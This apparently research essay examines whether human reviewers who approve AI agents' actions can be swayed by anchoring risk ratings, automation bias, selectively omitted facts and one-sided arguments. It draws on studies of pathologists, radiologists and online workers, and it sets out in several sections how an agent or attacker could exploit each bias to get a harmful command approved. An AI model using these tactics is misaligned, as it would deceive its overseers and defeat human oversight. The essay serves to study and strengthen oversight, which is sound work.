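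Anchoring affects approvals only when it moves the reviewer's estimate across her threshold for refusal. If she refuses anything above 50, the move from 60 to 40 turns a refusal into an approval. Suppose the agent rates every request at 10 and she always gives its rating a weight of 0.4. Her final estimate is 0.6*x* + 4, which exceeds 50 only when *x* is above about 77, so her threshold has in effect risen from 50 to about 77. Her sensitivity is unchanged, because a constant rating doesn't help her distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones, but her criterion has shifted towards approval and she will catch fewer dangerous requests.

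### When moving is the right thing to do

A weight of 0.4 is not evidence of bias in itself. If two people estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, some blend of the two estimates will usually beat either one. Let *s*₁ be the typical error of the reviewer and *s*₂ that of the agent. When neither errs in a consistent direction, the blend has an expected squared error of

(1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂²,

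which is smallest when

*w* = *s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

If the reviewer and the agent are equally accurate, the best weight for the agent's rating is 0.5. If the agent's errors are half the size of hers, it is 0.8, and if they are twice the size, it is 0.2. We can't tell from the 0.4 alone whether the reviewer in the example trusted the agent too much or too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about 30% of the way toward it when 50% would generally be rational.

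But the 50% benchmark assumes that the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and a curated report may be neither. Suppose the agent's ratings are too low by *b* points on average and the reviewer doesn't know it. The best weight for the agent's rating falls to *s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *b*²). If the reviewer and the agent each have typical errors of 10 points and the slant is 30 points, that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.09. Giving the agent's rating half the weight, which serves the reviewer well with an honest agent, would then be a serious mistake.

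An experiment can separate bias from good use of advice in two ways. The first is to show reviewers a rating they know is random, as with the wheel of fortune, so that any movement towards it is an error. The results are easy to interpret, but no real approval request comes with a rating known to be random, and random anchors are among the weaker ones. The second is to give reviewers an honest record of the agent's past accuracy, calculate from it the best weight to give the rating, and compare that with the weight they actually give it. The experimenters would also randomly assign high and low ratings to identical requests, and have a second group judge the same requests twice without seeing any rating, to measure how much people change their minds without advice.

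### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues came closest to such a test with experts and real AI advice. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then judged the same images again two weeks later with a prediction from an AI model. In each round they had ten seconds per image for half of the images and no time limit for the rest. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

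The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, participants moved their estimate across that line to agree with the model. This corrected an error in 29 cases and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all judgements. Overall, the advice still reduced the average error in percentage points.

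To measure how far the model's prediction moved participants, Rosbach and colleagues predicted each final estimate from the participant's own earlier estimate and the model's prediction. The two had nearly equal weight, 0.55 for the earlier estimate and 0.44 for the model's prediction.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
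| Weight on own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on AI prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements turned wrong | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Time pressure thus strengthened the pull without producing more reversals, though the errors in the reversed cases were larger. More experienced participants relied less on the model. Participants moved towards its prediction even when it was worse than their own first estimate, but they moved further when it was better.

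The true pull is probably weaker than 0.44, because no group judged the images twice without AI. A pathologist who looked at an image again without seeing the model's prediction would give a second estimate that tended towards the truth. The model's prediction also tends towards the truth, so the two would agree to some extent, and the calculation would count that agreement as the model's influence. The same problem affects the result for time pressure. Hurried first estimates are less accurate, so they predict the second ones less well and leave more for the model's prediction to account for. Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI.

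Even if time pressure does increase the weight people give to advice, the increase need not be a bias. Someone who has only ten seconds to look at an image will make a less accurate estimate herself, so the best weight for the advice, according to the formula, is higher. This may be why Rosbach and colleagues found an effect of time pressure but Röseler and colleagues, whose anchors were much less informative than a model's prediction, did not.

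The 7% figure is a share of all 560 judgements, including the many in which the model was right or the participant was already wrong. The chance that a wrong prediction overturns a correct judgement must be higher, and it is the relevant figure for a reviewer facing a curated report.

### Judges and prosecutors

Judges can also be anchored, including by a number from someone with an interest in the outcome. A textbook chapter, *Anchoring effect*, describes a 2001 study by Englich and Mussweiler in which the sentence a prosecutor demanded influenced trial judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. In the chapter's example, the prosecutor demands 34 months and the judge starts from that number.

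The objection about informed advice applies here too. A prosecutor knows the case and the usual sentences, so a judge could reasonably treat the demand as information. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Englich and others as evidence that random or uninformative numbers also sway judges, which would answer the objection. But Schley and Weingarten found random anchors to be weak or ineffective across the wider literature, so the finding about random numbers needs more support than the one about prosecutors' demands.

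The evidence for anchoring in legal decisions is good overall. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises a meta-analysis of some 30 years of experiments, which found that legal decision-makers anchor on prominent numbers, to a degree that depends on the situation. Because this result pools many different experiments, it is less certain than one from 36 groups answering the same question. No one is actually sentenced in these experiments, so although they show that long training does not make people immune to anchoring, they can't show what judges do in real cases.

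An agent's risk rating is more like a prosecutor's sentencing demand than a random number from a wheel of fortune, because it is relevant and comes from a party that knows the case but may favour one answer.

### Listing reasons why the number may be wrong

The remedy tested most directly against anchoring is "consider the opposite". Lord, Lepper and Preston introduced it in 1984 to correct biased social judgements, and other researchers later applied it to anchoring by having people write down reasons why the anchor may be wrong before giving a final figure. Grigorev's agent offered no rating, but it could have called the removal of duplicates low-risk. If he had been required to write down why that might be wrong, he might have written "the list may contain more than duplicates", and a few minutes of checking would have shown whether it did.

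In the best-known test of countering anchoring by listing opposing arguments, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low suggested price. The suggestion had less influence on experts who first had to list arguments against it. The selective recall account gave a reason to try this strategy, because if an anchor brings only supporting evidence to mind, deliberately looking for opposing evidence should help. Doubts about that account don't invalidate the result, but they remove the main theoretical reason to expect the strategy to work in other tasks.

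Evidence on debiasing is mixed, but later results are more favorable. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on the early research, concluded that attempts to reduce anchoring had generally not been very effective. Schley and Weingarten found smaller anchoring effects in studies that included a debiasing intervention. An earlier version of their work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a new experiment with 1,968 people, planned in advance, in which debiasing again reduced the effect. These results cover debiasing interventions as a group, so they don't show how much considering the opposite helps.

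A 2024 replication of work by Epley and Gilovich, listed on the University of Münster's page *Dr. Lukas Röseler*, found that forewarning people did not change the strength of anchoring. A warning on the approval screen about the agent's rating is therefore unlikely to help. Selecting reviewers who resist anchoring is also difficult. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing tests do not reliably measure who is prone to anchoring.

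Considering the opposite can make reviewers' decisions worse when the agent's rating is accurate, and trials with misleading anchors tend not to show this. A list of objections may push the reviewer away from good advice and lead her to refuse harmless actions. The method also takes time, and a reviewer who has to write a reason for each of a hundred requests will soon repeat the same one. A company that tries it should keep it for consequential actions and compare catch rates and false alarm rates with and without it. Another option is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

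### Is anchoring exploitable?

The report's author can easily trigger anchoring by including a rating. Although it lacked a control group, the experiment with pathologists supports this, so the grade is "measured on other AI advice". The evidence that incidental numbers in the report influence reviewers is disputed at best.

Anchoring pushes a reviewer towards approval whenever the first rating makes the action look safer than it is. The author chooses that rating and so controls which way the reviewer is pushed.

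The evidence only partly shows whether anchoring persists in trained people with something at stake. Pathologists and judges both moved towards the number they saw, although the effect was weaker among more experienced pathologists. The evidence on stakes conflicts and comes only from settings without AI. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment or in the one with 1,968 people, but incentives were associated with weaker anchoring across the studies in the meta-analysis. A small payment is also very different from being responsible for a live database.

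All of this evidence is also indirect, because most anchoring studies ask for a number, while a reviewer answers yes or no. In one of their four experiments, Röseler and colleagues gave people a hint, had them choose between two answers, and detected no anchoring. But the experiment had 60 participants instead of the planned 100, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Among the pathologists, a pull of up to 0.44 moved only 12% of judgements across the 25% line to the model's side, partly because many estimates were already on that side or too far from the line to cross it.

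A company could measure the effect on its own approvals by randomly giving half of its planted actions a rating of 10 and the rest a rating of 60. If reviewers caught 45% of the actions rated 60 but only 35% of those rated 10, the company would need about 373 planted actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a test, anchoring by a risk rating is best treated as probably exploitable, based on evidence from other kinds of AI advice.

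## Deference to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. Every approval request contains a recommendation, because the agent is asking to go ahead. That recommendation can replace the reviewer's own estimate rather than just shift it, as an anchor does.

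*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's incorrect directions. A reviewer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a danger because the agent's report did not flag it, and an error of commission if she allows an action because the agent recommended it, even though the command on her screen shows that it is harmful. The paper also gives an example that didn't involve AI, in which the UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, leading to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

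Complacency is a related failure of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls. He had stopped looking, so he wasn't weighing the car's judgement against his own. Relieving reviewers of other work should reduce complacency, but a reviewer who reads every command can still defer to the agent's account of it. Because either inattention or deference can cause an error of omission, Goddard (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, treats errors of commission as clearer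 evidence of automation bias.

### When skipping the check is reasonable

Trusting a reliable agent is often sensible, because a check is worth making only when the loss it is expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests. Twenty of them could destroy something that takes 24 hours (1,440 minutes) to restore, and the other 980 could cause at most ten minutes of trouble. Each request has a 1 in 500 chance of being faulty, and a two-minute check always finds the fault.

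Skipping the check on a routine request loses 10/500 = 0.02 minutes on average. Skipping it on a high-stakes request loses 1,440/500 = 2.88 minutes, which is longer than the check takes. The reviewer should check the twenty high-stakes requests and approve the rest at a glance. The table shows the time lost under this policy and two others, in minutes. The last column adds one harmful request that looks routine from its description but would cause a 24-hour loss.

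| Policy | Time spent checking | Expected damage | Total | Total with one disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 77 | 77 | 1,517 |
| Check what looks costly | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1,500 |
| Check everything | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,002 |

The best policy now costs 25 times as much. It worked before because faults occurred at random and the reviewer could tell costly requests from routine ones. Someone who wants a particular action approved chooses which request is faulty, and may also write the description the reviewer uses to sort requests. The agent's good record doesn't help her, because she can't use a record of accidental faults to estimate how likely a deliberate one is.

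Checking everything still loses the most time of any policy in this example. If she is certain there is a disguised request, checking everything would be worthwhile only if that request did more than about 32 hours of damage. If the chance is one in 100, the damage would have to exceed about 135 days. She would do better to sort requests by something the agent doesn't write, such as a list of what each command will change.

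### An early test with a fallible aid

An experiment on automation bias has to show that people relied on a machine when they had better information in front of them. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an early attempt with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, as in a simple flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

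Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted them, and only one student followed none.

On average, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, estimating it at about 82% when the aid was right 94% of the time. A reviewer may therefore know that an agent makes mistakes and still act as though the request in front of her contains none.

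The aid did improve the students' overall results. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But that comparison weights every event equally. If the aid had failed on the few events that mattered most, the students might have been better off without it. The students also had little reason to care about the outcome, since they took part for course credit.

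### What the 26% measures

Goddard's thesis contains two figures, from different studies, that come up in discussions of automation bias in medicine. One is that advice overturns a correct judgement in 6% to 11% of consultations, and the other is that wrong advice raises the risk of error by 26%.

The 6% to 11% range comes from four studies in which clinicians answered a question, consulted a computer system and answered again. Friedman and others found in 1999 that 6% of cases went from right to wrong, while 12% went from wrong to right. In 2003, Berner and others counted 21 harmful changes in 272 cases, or 8%. Westbrook and others found a rate of 7% in 2005, in a study where the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. McKibbon and others reported 11% in 2006, but their clinicians searched electronic sources they had chosen themselves.

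None of these studies controlled for people changing their minds without help, so some of the harmful changes might have happened anyway. The percentages are shares of all consultations, including those in which the system was right. Both limitations also apply to the reversals among Rosbach's pathologists.

The 26% comes from a small meta-analysis in the same thesis. Goddard pooled four experiments that compared health professionals who saw erroneous computer output with others who judged without it. Those who saw it made the error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), and the others in 172 of 407 (42%). After weighting the studies, she found a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is a relative increase, equal to about 12 percentage points, and it applies only when the computer is wrong.

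Three of the four experiments were about reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten medication orders, which is hardly a test of advice. Goddard's description of one ECG study gives different counts from her calculation. Leaving out that study and the nursing study lowers the estimate only to about 22%, but this figure comes from 480 ECG readings in two studies, published in 1995 and 2003.

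Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
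|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored alone. Even so, the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

As a system improves, the mistakes it leads people to make can become a larger share of the remaining mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

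### When objecting takes more work than agreeing

Agreeing with a machine usually takes less effort than correcting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference matters, using 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure beside it for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. They made the first three either all right or all wrong, and scored the workers on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

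Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the rest only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to supply a figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so their accuracy didn't suffer. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for the workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have moved the criterion towards acceptance without making the workers any worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias but doesn't mention that accuracy was unchanged.

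An approval screen creates the same imbalance if allowing an action takes one click but refusing it requires a written reason. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of such a screen. When nearly all requests are harmless, a slightly lower false alarm rate could raise accuracy even if reviewers miss more of the dangerous ones.

The quality of the first three suggestions did not affect later answers, so an agent, or someone influencing it, can't count on gaining trust by starting with a few good requests. But Beck and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. A coding agent may also send hundreds of sensible requests before a bad one, far more than three, and no one has yet run the equivalent test with a record that long.

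Bonuses didn't help either. Half of the workers could win £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average to someone already earning £1.95 for the task, so the result is weak evidence about people who would be held responsible for a mistake.

The strongest predictor of performance was the workers' attitude to AI. About a week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. Sceptics caught more errors than workers with favourable views and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate such systems.

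Choosing reviewers for their scepticism would be premature. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Suspicion also helped on this test because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the same suspicion might produce mostly false alarms.

The type of error affected detection more than anything the researchers varied between groups. Workers caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen. Someone planting an error would choose this last type. But the misses may not have come from deference. Many workers may not have understood the rules, and no group did the task without suggestions for comparison.

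Response times were a weak guide to mistakes, since workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they answered correctly or not. In the statistical model, however, workers who took longer over the whole task were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Time stamps may therefore help a company find hurried reviewers, but the company could still miss many individual mistakes.

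### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

Benk and Miller included a group without AI among the five designs they tested on people looking for themes in sets of words. In this task, a hit is correctly saying that the theme is present, and a false alarm is saying so when it is absent. A person with a lower criterion accepts a theme on weaker evidence. The group without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, so they were reluctant to say a theme was present.

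| Design | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

With explanations, the criterion fell from 1.16 to 0.82. For a participant with a *d′* of 1, that shift would raise the acceptance rate from 25% to 37% for themes that were present and from 5% to 9% for themes that were absent. Accuracy was similar across the designs, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this change.

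The largest shift occurred with explanations, which are supposed to help people notice bad advice. The gap between explanations (−0.34) and a plain recommendation (−0.19) is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The evidence that exploring without a recommendation (−0.09) is safer than receiving one is weaker, because that gap is less than twice its standard error. Exploring also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision versus 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

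Participants did ten practice rounds with feedback and then ten without it. The groups that received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds further as they gained experience between the two stages. The group without AI and the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not.

A lower threshold for saying "present" isn't necessarily worse. People working alone said it so rarely that even balanced advice would have led them to say it more often, and the change brought their criterion closer to neutral. The same shift would be dangerous in approvals because the agent always recommends approval. Accepting a theme corresponds to accepting the agent's claim that an action is fine, so in the tests of reviewers, where a hit is a refusal, the same tendency would appear as a higher *c* and a lower catch rate.

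Knowledge of such puzzles made no difference to the threshold, so Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. The result is a good reason to doubt that expertise makes people immune, but all the participants were lay people from an online panel, so it doesn't show how a security engineer would respond to a request in her own field. Among the radiologists, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

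### People who distrust the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others, which Beck and colleagues cite, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed humans, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A reviewer who has just caught her agent in a mistake may likewise refuse harmless requests for a while. Kahn and colleagues contrast two cases from the American military. Operators of the Army's Patriot missile system followed incorrect directions from the automation, while in a case involving the Navy's AEGIS system, a bias against the automation caused harm. Kahn and colleagues trace the difference to the two services' training and procedures, so an organisation's habits seem able to lead people to trust automation too much or too little.

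Direct comparisons of machine and human advice also cast doubt on the idea that people generally defer to machines. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people received numerical predictions about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three. The participants in the third experiment were civil servants, and they followed the algorithm less than they followed the expert.

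These results count against the idea that machines have special authority. They don't show that people resist machine advice, because the comparison was with human advice, not with people's unaided judgement. A reviewer who defers to an agent as much as she would to a colleague can still approve something dangerous.

According to Beck and colleagues, a 2024 study of national security decisions by Horowitz and Kahn found that people's knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task influenced whether they relied on AI too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues add that people with no knowledge of a technology may fear and reject it, while those with a little may become overconfident. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more trusting.

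Some medical studies could have found automation bias but did not. In one that Goddard mentions, software marked suspicious areas on scans. Its false alarms generally looked different from the mistakes people make, so the readers could easily dismiss them. A curated report removes this protection, because its author can make the dangerous request resemble the harmless ones. Algorithm aversion is also an unreliable defence, because it develops after people see a machine fail, and a report can hide the machine's failures. Several studies in Goddard's review found more complacency with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable, and in some cases people performed better with less reliable ones.

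### Is automation bias exploitable?

An agent writing an approval request can trigger automation bias simply by recommending the action. Benk and Miller's results suggest that a supporting explanation strengthens the effect, though only one experiment, with word puzzles, shows this. Other influences are harder for the agent to use, because the effort of refusing depends mostly on the approval screen and the reviewer's attitude to AI formed before they encountered the agent.

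A reviewer who defers to the agent will approve its request, because the agent is always asking to proceed. A reviewer who waits for a warning will also approve when none appears. Algorithm aversion leads some reviewers to refuse instead, but it is unlikely to develop if the agent hides its mistakes.

The bias also persists in trained people other than the radiologists. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes clinicians who accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they did not need. There is early evidence of the bias with language models too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias even when it was wrong.

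Evidence is mixed on whether a sense of responsibility protects people from deferring too much to a system. In two of the studies Goddard reviewed, holding people accountable made them more vigilant. In another, telling people they were accountable had no effect, but those who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, made fewer errors. BrainFacts reports that reminding people they were responsible for a hiring decision did not help.

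All three answers point to an exploitable bias, and the evidence is graded "measured on other AI advice". Anthropic's test of 1,053 people doesn't justify a higher grade because no group judged the same commands without an agent asking for approval, so the test can't show how much of what participants missed was due to deference. The evidence is still stronger than for anchoring by a risk rating, since some of the other experiments compared people who had a machine's advice with people who worked without it.

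## Reports that leave things out

The message that persuaded Grigorev may have contained no false statements, but it left out the swapped state file. Selective presentation means reporting true facts while leaving out those that would change the decision. The omission was probably an accident here, but someone who wanted the command approved could have written the same message on purpose.

An agent trying to mislead its reviewer has a good reason to omit facts instead of inventing them. A false number or a bad recommendation may conflict with something else on the reviewer's screen, but a reviewer can check every statement in a selective report and find no errors. To notice an omission, the reviewer has to know what else the report could have contained.

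### Three passes out of ten

Suppose a test passes 90% of the time if an action is safe and 50% of the time if it is not. A reviewer starts out thinking that the action is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the agent reports three passes. If it ran three tests and reported them all, her belief that the action is safe should rise to

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 85%.

Now suppose the agent ran ten tests and reported three that passed. It could have written that report whenever at least three of the ten passed. With a safe action, this is practically certain. With an unsafe one, the chance is 1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 0.945, so her belief should be

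1 / (1 + 0.945) ≈ 51%.

The three passes are real in both cases, but in the second she learns almost nothing from them, because the agent could nearly always have found three passes to report. The table also shows what she should believe if she saw all ten results.

| What the reviewer learns | Belief that the action is safe |
|---|---|
| Three tests run, three passed | 85% |
| Three passes picked from five tests | 66% |
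| Three passes picked from ten tests | 51% |
| All ten results: eight passed | 82% |
| All ten results: seven passed | 33% |
| All ten results: five passed | 0.6% |

An unsafe action passes five of ten tests on average, so a report could show three passes and leave out the other results. Those three passes seem to justify 85% confidence that the action is safe, when the full results could justify less than 1%.

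A reviewer who believes that the agent ran only three tests, and who settles on 85%, has reasoned correctly from what she knows. She shows a bias only if she knows, or has good reason to suspect, that the agent chose which results to report and she still ends up near 85%. If she is unsure, her estimate should fall part of the way. For example, if she thinks it equally likely that the agent ran only three tests or picked the results from ten, she should settle on about 62%.

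### What a rational reader infers from silence

Economists have studied how much a reader should doubt an interested party. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws, and he earns more when the buyer purchases more.

Suppose the product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, and the salesman can show a certificate of the grade or keep quiet. A salesman with a 5 will show it. The buyer can then infer that silence means a 4 at best, so a salesman with a 4 will show his certificate too, and the same reasoning continues down the grades. The buyer ends up treating silence as a sign of the worst grade, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding his.

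Milgrom's proof covers more complicated data. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high. The estimate is therefore never lower than the full data would justify. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't overestimate quality on average. The estimate must therefore always match the full data, so the report conceals nothing that would change it.

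The argument works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom says explicitly that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests studying the case where the buyer can't check how many data points the salesman has, but doesn't explore it. Someone reviewing an agent's request is usually in that buyer's position, because she rarely knows how many tests the agent ran, which files it opened or what alternatives it considered.

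Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, which is closer to the position of a reviewer with a long log and little time. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This inference is useful when the data are grades or measurements. But when tests can only pass or fail, the reviewer can infer only that the seven unreported results are no better than a pass, so each could be either a pass or a fail.

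A reviewer can't apply this scepticism to everything an agent leaves out either, or she would refuse almost every request. Most omissions are harmless, since a usable report has to leave out nearly all of the log. She needs to know which facts an honest report would have included, and she may not know this when the task is unfamiliar.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

In experiments, people are less sceptical of missing information than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a disclosure game in which a sender held private information and a receiver acted on what the sender chose to reveal. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when the sender disclosed nothing.

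Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they expected. Receivers believed the withheld information was better than it was, and their actions matched that belief, so they weren't just careless. Senders' expectations about the receivers were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended on those expectations. People in the author's position could therefore anticipate how readers would treat an omission and take advantage of it.

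The receivers made their mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. Reviewers also get little feedback, because one who allows a harmful action may never hear about it, or may hear weeks later from someone who doesn't connect it with her decision. A tester could provide feedback by planting an action and afterwards showing her what the report had left out.

In a disclosure game, the receiver knows that the sender has something to reveal. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied omissions that readers had no cue to notice. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and, last, "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged under each branch. Other groups saw the same tree with three branches removed. If these groups had noticed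 the missing causes, they should have added those causes' share of failures to "all other problems".

| Branches removed | Share that belonged under "all other problems" | Share people put there |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

The middle column adds up the estimates from people who saw the whole tree. Those who saw a pruned tree raised the last category somewhat, but most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see. Experienced garage mechanics also failed to notice what the tree left out. In a related test, splitting one branch into two made people think that cause was more important. An author could likewise make a safeguard in a report seem more important by listing it as two.

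The result can also be explained without a bias. People normally assume that such a diagram includes the main causes, and the researchers left some out without warning them. To show a bias, an experiment has to tell people that the material is incomplete. Reviewers likewise assume that a list of an action's risks includes the main ones, which is reasonable if the agent is honest.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave people the background facts of legal disputes, then showed some of them one side's arguments and others both sides' arguments. Those who read one side knew that the other side had arguments, and could have worked out many of them from the background. Their judgements still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident than people who had read both. Asking them to assess the relative strength of the two sides reduced the effect but did not remove it.

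The confidence result suggests that reviewers may not ask for more information when a report is thin. A one-sided case leaves fewer questions open, so a reviewer can feel that she knows enough. Formal methods such as analysis of competing hypotheses don't necessarily help, because she can only use them to weigh the evidence she has, and the agent supplies that evidence.

### Checking an answer after reading it

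An AI system that argues for its answer also presents one side. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people can judge such answers and whether simple changes to the procedure help. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In Study 1, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had recorded an early OpenAI model's answers in advance and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again.

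On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy improved from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it. They moved towards its answer less when it was wrong. Based on the average shifts in log-odds, someone who first gave the model's answer a 50% chance would have gone to about 69% if it was wrong and 82% if it was right.

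Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They then deferred less. From a starting point of 50%, the average shift would have taken them to 74%, compared with 83% for people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the planned test showed no reliable improvement, and the people who read the arguments gave less well calibrated probabilities.

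For approvals, the improvement on questions the model got wrong could matter more than overall accuracy, because a curated report is dangerous only when its recommendation is wrong. But the model was wrong on one question in four. Dangerous requests are much rarer than that, so an argument against every action might mostly cause false alarms. The argument also has to come from a source whose aim is to find a fault. In Study 1 the researchers told the same model to argue both sides, whereas a curated report's author might supply a weak objection.

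Participants got the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model. It would also fail against a report of selected true statements, since true statements don't contradict one another.

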